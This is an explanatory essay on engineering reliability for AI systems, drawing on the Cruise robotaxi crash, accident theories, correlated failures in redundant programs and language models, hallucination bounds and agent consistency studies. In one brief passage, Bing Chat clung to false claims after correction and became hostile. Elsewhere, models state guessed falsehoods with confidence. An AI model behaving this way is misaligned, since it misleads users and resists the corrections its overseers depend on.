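The word "unavoidable" fits less well, because the delay of a twentieth of a second was a design choice. Koopman suggests a short wait for remote assistance before a car moves after a collision, which would have loosened the coupling but blocked some traffic. Perrow wanted to abandon only technologies such as nuclear power, whose potential for catastrophe he thought too great, and was willing to tolerate and improve others, such as chemical plants. A robotaxi can't kill thousands of people at once, so his theory would probably have led Cruise to build a simpler car that stops and waits, or to keep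 a human safety driver on board for longer.

A central criticism of Perrow's theory is that it cannot be refuted. If a complex, tightly coupled plant has an accident, the theory seems confirmed. If it has none, a supporter can reply that not enough time has passed, much as Perrow did when he explained why there had not been more accidents like Three Mile Island. Andrew Hopkins, in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), added that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough for others to measure them, and that the theory covers only a small share of accidents. Hopkins later argued that even Three Mile Island had ordinary causes, such as managers who missed warnings.

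Defenders of the theory can answer by using it to compare systems. *Operationalizing and Testing Normal Accidents in Petrochemical Plants and Refineries* (Frederick Wolf, 2001) found more accidental releases at the more complex and tightly coupled refineries. The claim that the accident rate rises with complexity and coupling is more useful than the claim that an accident will happen eventually, which only means that the rate is above zero and which no finite record can disprove. The comparative claim could turn out to be false, though one crash at one company can't test it.

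Matthijs Maas applied normal accident theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even narrow AI applications are often opaque, tightly coupled to other systems and used in competitive settings, so their failures can spread quickly and are hard to detect in time. He also thought that knowing which features cause such accidents could help regulators make them less likely. The Cruise crash supports his point about speed, but opacity mattered less because engineers could trace the car's second movement to a tracking error and a map label.

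### High-reliability research: some organisations rarely fail

Other researchers studied organisations that ran hazardous systems well. At Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues observed air traffic controllers, an electricity company and the crews of Navy aircraft carriers. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described how authority in these organisations shifts under pressure. In routine periods, orders come down the hierarchy. When the pace picks up, the people who know most about the problem take over, whatever their rank, and in emergencies everyone takes a role they have rehearsed.

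*Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), by the psychologist Karl Weick with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, attributes the results of high-reliability organisations to habits of attention. Members of these organisations treat small failures as signs of bigger ones, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to front-line work. In one example, a seaman on an aircraft carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. His superiors diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found it, and commended him the next day.

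Cruise behaved very differently. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Remote operators had seen and heard it happen, but Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise spoke to them until weeks later. The incident team first rated the crash as minor. One employee recalled that colleagues abandoned the response playbook because it took too much manual work. Executives focused on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the first impact. On 3 October engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cars with the same software stayed on the road for about three more weeks.

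A high-reliability organisation would probably have taken the fleet off the road that day. It might also have acted sooner on earlier trouble, such as Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews. But once the car had stopped, even the most alert control-room staff could not have prevented the dragging, because the car moved off before any of them had connected to it. Attentive staff could only have helped earlier, by asking during design what the car would do with a person underneath it.

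Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation. The Cruise car did not work this way, because it acted on a doubtful classification without checking with a person.

The rule of three shows a weakness in the evidence for this school. Researchers chose organisations partly for their good records, and some of those with good records will have been lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a different objection in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He searched the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never produced an accidental detonation or launch, and found a series of dangerous near misses. He also found that organisations had reasons to hide their failures, which kept them from learning.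 Cruise's report to NHTSA is an example of the behaviour he described. La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had studied how some organisations achieve very low failure rates and had never promised that any could reach zero. This defence is fair, but it narrows the disagreement with Perrow, who agreed that good management makes accidents rarer.

### Leveson: accidents as failures of control

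Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, instead asks what should have stopped the system from entering a dangerous state. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a matter of control. Designers identify the hazards, write constraints that rule them out, and make sure something enforces each constraint. Every controller, whether a program, a driver or a regulator, acts on a model of the thing it controls, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong.

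Her method sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds: an action that is missing when needed, one that causes harm when given, one that comes too early or too late, and one that lasts too long or stops too soon. The crash included at least three of these, since the emergency stop was missing, the pull-over caused harm and the braking came late. The method also covers the organizations that oversee the car. California's regulators depended on Cruise for information about its crashes, and the Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency.

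Before launch, this approach would have led Cruise to a rule that the car must not move after a collision until it is clear that nobody is underneath. Koopman recommends nearly the same rule. Such a rule is easy to write in hindsight, but Leveson's analysis would not have required anyone to predict that a Nissan would throw a woman across a lane, because it begins with the hazard and works back to its causes. Engineers would only have had to ask how a car might come to move with a person beneath it, and people end up under cars in many ordinary ways.

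Leveson and three colleagues criticised both rival schools in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They argued that Perrow was too pessimistic because he treated safety engineering mainly as adding backups, when engineers can also remove hazards or loosen coupling. They faulted high-reliability research for confusing reliability with safety. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI and argues that hazard analysis must cover the people and institutions around a model as well as the model.

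Perrow's supporters can reply that engineers will always miss some hazards and that every new constraint makes the system more complex. A rule that keeps cars still after a collision, for instance, will sometimes leave one in the way of an ambulance. Another limitation of Leveson's method is that it lists the ways control can fail without estimating how often they will, and she is sceptical of such probabilities for software. Cruise could have adopted her rule and still not known how often a car would fail to detect someone underneath. On 2 October a remote operator could at least have seen the woman's feet and lower legs, which were visible in the left-side camera the whole time.

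## Twenty-seven programs that failed together: why added safeguards leave risk

An obvious response to a crash like Cruise's is to add safeguards. How much they reduce risk depends on whether they tend to miss the same hazards. If each of two safeguards misses 1 hazard in 100, and a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss only 1 in 10,000. Engineers call this condition independence. Perrow doubted that real safeguards meet it, and software engineers have tested whether it holds.

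In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen at UCLA proposed N-version programming. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will almost always outvote a faulty one. By the mid-1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish railways were doing the same for signals around Gothenburg.

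### The experiment

Nancy Leveson, whose theory of accidents as failures of control came later, worked with John Knight of the University of Virginia to test the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports on 27 programs written by students, nine in Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether the echoes fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

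The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, and the average was about 700 failures per million. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight did.

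Even if the programs failed independently, two or more would sometimes fail on the same input. To calculate how often, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to find the probability that no program fails on an input and the probability that exactly one does, then subtracted both from 1. With their data, this gives about 127 such coincidences in a million inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code. The observed count was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the expected one. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

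In the published counts, a program picked at random failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and a second program picked at random failed on about 13 of those 700. The second program's failure rate was therefore about 2% on inputs where the first had failed, compared with 0.07% on inputs in general.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. That mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities,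 so the distance between the programmers did not prevent shared mistakes.

### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, had imposed no development method and had set a small problem with a six-page specification. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which six teams had removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical.

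In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that independence concerns failures, whereas the UCLA team had counted faults. The number of shared faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. The cosine mistake appeared in four programs but made more than one fail on the same input only eight times, while many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The 64-page UCLA specification had prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ.

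Their best evidence came from a separate NASA project, in which four universities wrote 20 programs with a method close to UCLA's. Again, the failures were not independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports that work. John Kelly, who had been one of the critics, was a co-author.

The complaint about students and small problems is still partly valid, since professionals working on a large system might share more mistakes or fewer. Knight and Leveson had said that their result might not extend to other programs. They had also never claimed that voting was useless. An average trio of their programs, voting two out of three, failed about 40 times per million tests, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, the trio would have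 failed about once per million tests. Voting greatly reduced failures, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures more than thirtyfold.

### Why separate work does not produce separate failures

Two NASA researchers had already explained how this could happen even if the programmers had nothing in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave every input x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on x. For one particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Nobody knows which input will come next, though, so the probability that matters is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

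chance that one program fails = average of θ

chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every input is equally difficult. Separately written programs therefore fail independently, on average, only in that case, which is rare in real tasks.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and defeat a program one time in ten, while the other 99% defeat it one time in 10,000:

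average of θ = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

average of θ² = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001

The two programs fail together on about 1 input in 10,000. If their failures were independent, the rate would be 0.0011 squared, or about 1 in 830,000, so joint failures are about 80 times as common as they would be under independence. This is because the same inputs tend to be hard for both programs. When the first program fails, the input is a hard one nine times out of ten, and the second program then has a one-in-ten chance of failing too.

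Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and the designer wants a voting system that fails on fewer than one input in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed with the spread of difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. On any input where more than half of all programs fail, adding versions makes the result worse, because the majority is usually wrong.

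The model explains why programs fail together, but it cannot supply a failure rate for a new system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that estimating θ for an input would take many separately written programs. Testing cannot supply the rate at the strictest targets either. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates that life-critical software needs. Joint failures would be too rare to show up in any practical test.

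### Slices of cheese and the beta factor

The British psychologist James Reason drew the best-known picture of layered defences, in which each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. Front-line workers create some holes through slips and shortcuts, while designers and managers create others years before an accident. The holes open, close and move, and harm occurs when holes in every slice line up.

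In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the holes tend to be in the same places, where the task is hard, so adding slices helps less than it would if the holes were placed at random.

For hardware, engineers put a number on shared causes with the beta factor, which nuclear safety analysts developed in the 1970s. Beta (β) is the fraction of a safeguard's failures whose cause disables its partner as well. If two identical safeguards each have a probability of failure on demand p, then:

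chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 100 and β at 5%, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is 0.00009. They add up to about 1 in 1,700, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the safeguards failed independently. A third identical safeguard shrinks only the second term, so all three still fail together about once in 2,000 demands. At that point it is better to look for the shared cause than to add a fourth.

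An average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs behaved as if β were about 2%. In the example with 1% hard inputs, β would be about 9%. Analysts can choose a value for pumps and valves from experience with similar equipment, but they have much less experience with AI safeguards.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reported in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that developers of the most capable AI systems were making little explicit use of these ideas. None of the company or government safety frameworks they examined mentioned diverse, layered designs. The frameworks relied mainly on adjusting the AI model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

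### Shared errors among AI models

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs by themselves, have made extra versions easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave 23 models the 1986 specification and asked each for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

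Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, both of which require finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in programs written in different languages. Among pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

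Ron and colleagues found that two-out-of-three voting reduced the average from 387 failures per million to 131, and they consider the approach useful in practice. Much of that gain comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and which any two better programs can outvote. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, not far above the trios' 131. Voting protected well against an unusually bad version but much less against the mistake that many versions shared.

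Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the same effect on 224 programming problems with twelve language models. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell to 27% for three programs and 24% for five. Varying the prompts, including asking for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. Most of the twelve models were small or old. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but separate attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

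Forecasting experiments show how little extra copies can add. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of one model, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

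Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and no number of copies could be equivalent to more than 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy alone was right 70.2%.

Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known, and finds correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that is probably unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone produces the same error in every forecaster. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more often than independence predicts just because some questions are harder than others. This matters for deciding whether the companies' shared training data is to blame, but someone relying on a second model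 as a safeguard is exposed to the joint errors whatever their cause.

In all of these experiments the models worked separately, and the researchers then compared or combined the answers. Developers often use a second copy of a model to review the first copy's work instead. A reviewer may do better than a voter, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one, especially if the reviewer can run the code. It may also do worse if it accepts a plausible argument that it would not have come up with itself. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents built on the same model, citing experiments in which such agents often failed together. The experiments support this warning, but they do not show how many errors a reviewing copy would miss.

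### When a second safeguard helps a great deal

Added safeguards reduce risk most when they tend to fail on different inputs. If the second program in the earlier example has its own 1% of hard inputs, none of which are hard for the first, the two fail together only about once in 4.8 million inputs. That is nearly 500 times less often than when they shared hard inputs, and less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues describe how project managers try to force such differences by giving teams different programming languages or testing methods. Aircraft designers go further and install instruments that measure speed or altitude using different physical principles.

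Even identical copies of a program can help if they run under different conditions. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy survived 82% of the software failures that stopped the first, because many of these failures depended on the exact state of the machine. In another study, researchers gave some of Knight and Leveson's programs a slightly altered version of an input that had made them fail. The chance of failing again ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault.

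A second program is also more useful when the system has a safe state to fall back on. In the Gothenburg system, the signals turned red whenever the two programs disagreed, so a dangerous signal required both to make the same error at once. This caused some needless stops. A robotaxi has no equally simple fallback, because a car that stops in traffic can itself be a hazard.

Extra versions of a program do not protect against a mistake in their shared specification. Bloomfield and Rushby write that every modern aircraft accident attributed to software systems resulted from the requirements or the analysis behind them, and none from a program that departed from its specification. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly for this reason. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations in which software and systems engineers catch errors in requirements.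 Airbus did use separately written software in its A320.

A developer can measure whether a second safeguard helps by testing it on the inputs that defeated the first one. To claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 100, the developer needs the usual 300 trials without a miss, all on those inputs. The same test works for a human reviewer. Finding enough of these inputs takes a lot of testing when the first safeguard is good, since an average program from the 1986 experiment would need more than 400,000 random inputs to produce 300 failures. Testing the second program on ordinary inputs takes far less work, but for those programs it would have given a failure rate of 0.07%, when the rate on inputs that defeated the first program was about 2%.

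## False answers from language models: why training leaves an error rate

In the voting experiments, language models from different companies often made the same mistakes, and adding more copies to the vote did not correct them. A single model's mistakes can also be hard to spot, because it states plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same confident tone as facts. In May 2025, the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

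Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to introduce two claims. They argue that the first stage of training would produce errors even if the training text contained none, and that many of these errors survive later stages because the usual tests reward guessing. The same four researchers published a revised version that includes an experiment, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

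### From generating answers to judging them

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer trains a model on a huge collection of text until the probability it gives each possible text is close to how often that text would occur. The result is a base model, which further training turns into an assistant. A base model that only recited its training texts, or answered "I don't know" to everything, would never state a falsehood, but neither kind would be a good model of the language, which is the aim of pretraining.

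Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors by using the model as a judge. The judge takes a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training data. The other half are falsehoods, picked at random from all the plausible ones. If E is the number of plausible falsehoods, the judge calls a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The bound is:

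error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false text. The misjudgment rate is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge calls valid and the share of real text that those statements make up.

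The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model generates falsehoods. If the judge classifies a falsehood as valid, the model generates that falsehood with probability above 1/E. The same falsehood appears in the test with probability only 1/(2E), which explains the factor of 2. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model has given each of them a probability of at most 1/E. A calibrated model still gives the rejected statements, as a group, about as much probability as they have in real text. The valid ones account for at most V/E of that, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

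Suppose a model has to state a birthday that its training data never mentioned, and it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misjudgment rate is 1/2. δ is zero because the judge accepts no date. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that guesses a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

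The argument depends on δ being small, which is a weak form of calibration. Weather forecasters are calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance. Pretraining tends to make δ small because a model scores worse in training when it gives too little probability to text that occurs. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the judge's threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would improve the score, so training tends to continue until no such gain remains.

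### Facts that appear only once

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. No pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model can give it reliably only if the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face a fact it has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many others are missing from it, though the facts seen once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

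For facts without any pattern, the bound becomes:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears nowhere else in the training data, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.2, the second term is 2/364 or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must then give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time.

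Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%, the share of one-off facts. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate in this example would be at most about 20.1%, so a calibrated model can come close to the floor. The proven floor is much lower for small collections, at only about 8% for a million statements with the same 20% share.

Language models also hallucinate about facts that appear many times in their training data. They have often invented references, even though researchers list their publications on web pages, CVs and journal sites. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. They give a similar explanation for errors in counting letters. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, probably because it processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model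 trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and found one. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but no model can work out a birthday that is missing from its training data.

### What the bound assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, which favors the model because real text contains mistakes that it may repeat. They also assume that each fact has only one wording, and expect more errors if there are several. For anyone who wants a failure rate, the more important assumption is that questions arrive as often as the corresponding facts occur in the training data. If users ask mostly about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times, they will see fewer errors than the bound implies. The 18% is therefore a rate for one set of operating conditions.

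The bound also depends on calibration, which further training can weaken. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding some answers over others. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) attributed this to training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. The bound therefore does not give an error rate for the assistants people use, all of which have had further training.

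Another criticism, made in *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, had no notion of truth beyond the training source. If a model learned from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. The 2025 version avoids this problem by letting the analyst decide which statements are errors, as long as the training text contains none of them. Deciding that is still difficult for real answers, many of which mix true claims with false ones.

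### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, so by the bound it could not be calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise states that accuracy will never reach 100% but that a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. Pan and colleagues would count such a refusal as reliable behaviour when the system's reasoning is incomplete or lacks support.

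Most tests of language models discourage admitting uncertainty, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than "I don't know" earns. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave a little. They argue that developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, which favours models that guess.

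They propose to deduct points for errors and to state the rule in the question itself. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty for an error should be t/(1 − t) points:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

If p is the model's chance of being right, answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than the threshold t, while "I don't know" scores zero. A correct answer earns 1 point, and with t at 75%, an error loses 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline.

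The 2026 paper tests an equivalent rule on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers ran four models from 2025 with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, which lowered the usual accuracy score. All four models showed this pattern. The researchers then stated in each question that declining to answer would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors. Under this rule, all four models scored higher with the safeguard than without it.

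The safeguard reduced GPT-5's errors partly by making it abstain more often. Wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, but the share of questions left unanswered rose from about 7% to 44%. Among the questions it did answer, the share it got wrong fell less, from about 47% to 25%. The remaining errors are probably cases in which the model made the same mistake twice, which is again the problem of shared errors.

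The proof about base models is stronger than the explanation of why hallucinations persist. The experiment shows which safeguards score best under a given rule, but the researchers did not train any models under the new rule. Developers also consider more than accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA because it often declined to answer. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, which was wrong on more than three-quarters of the questions.

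Kalai and colleagues argue that web search reduces hallucinations but that benchmark scores still reward a guess when the search finds nothing. They acknowledge that users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model could do well on their tests and still apply the wrong threshold in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" ignores severity, so a single penalty would treat a wrong birthday the same as a harmful reply to someone in crisis.

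### Average and consistent performance

An accuracy score is an average, so it does not show whether a model gets the same questions right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for this consistency on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question, which appears in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

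A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would score 97% on both measures. The drop to 86% means that the models answered at least a tenth of the questions correctly on some tries or variants and incorrectly on others. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and don't show its worst.

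Someone who asks one of these questions once has a 2% to 4% chance of a wrong answer from the best models. The lower consistency score shows how many of the questions will eventually produce a failure if enough people ask them. Neither number measures the error rate in everyday use, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined consistency in agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made some tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. They grouped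 their twelve measures under four headings.

| Aspect | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and cost about the same | Outcomes varied for every model. Agents chose similar actions each time but in a different order |
| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, formats change or the instructions have new wording | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still caused trouble for many |
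| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both | Confidence matched success better in newer models. On GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how severe the violations are | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

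For a single task, the measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, it equals 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has the same accuracy but would score about 0.04 over a large number of runs. The first agent is much easier to use safely, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

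The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where they could, but results still varied. One source is rounding, which can differ with the load on the server. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA.

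Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would not need a separate reliability score, but no current model is always right. They acknowledge limits to their study, including the use of only two benchmarks and the reliance on a language model to judge violations. The customer-service test is too small to measure rare harm well. It has 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks, and by the rule of three an agent with no violations in any of them could still commit one in about 2% of runs. Even that estimate assumes that repeated runs of the same task are independent. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score so that averaging could not hide a rare disaster.

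They also explain why they do not report a conventional failure rate. Agents may meet any web page, tool or instruction, so nobody can add up failures over a fixed list of inputs with known frequencies, as Pai did for aircraft systems. Their measures let researchers compare agents, but cannot alone show that an agent meets an acceptance criterion in service.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter more when an agent takes many steps to complete a task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is:

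0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 (100 times) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete only about 37% of 100-step tasks without an error. To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but about 57% of its 100-step tasks contain no error. Uneven difficulty makes backup safeguards less useful, but here it increases the share of error-free tasks, because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks.

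Correction changes the result even more. If the agent or a separate check catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing a run without one rises to about 90%. An agent that regularly completes long tasks must therefore make very few errors or repair most of them. Human reviewers can also correct errors. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

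Errors can also make later errors more likely, in which case the calculation is too optimistic. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat preview found that it became erratic in long conversations. It stuck to false claims after users corrected it and sometimes turned hostile. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Rabanser and colleagues say it is still an open question how quickly such errors build up as tasks get longer.

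## Testing an automatic emergency brake: how much driving would prove it safe enough

An automatic emergency brake has a much narrower job than an AI agent. It monitors the road ahead and brakes hard when a collision seems imminent. Governments publish crash statistics for the same roads, so engineers can choose an acceptable failure rate in advance and calculate how far test cars must drive to show that the brake meets it.

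ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers systems that work as designed but meet situations beyond their abilities. An earlier edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. ISO 21448 includes a worked example of an automatic emergency brake. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) turns this example into a step-by-step model, then assesses ten ways to reduce the driving it requires. Continental, a car-parts supplier, funded the work.

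### From a hazard to a driving distance

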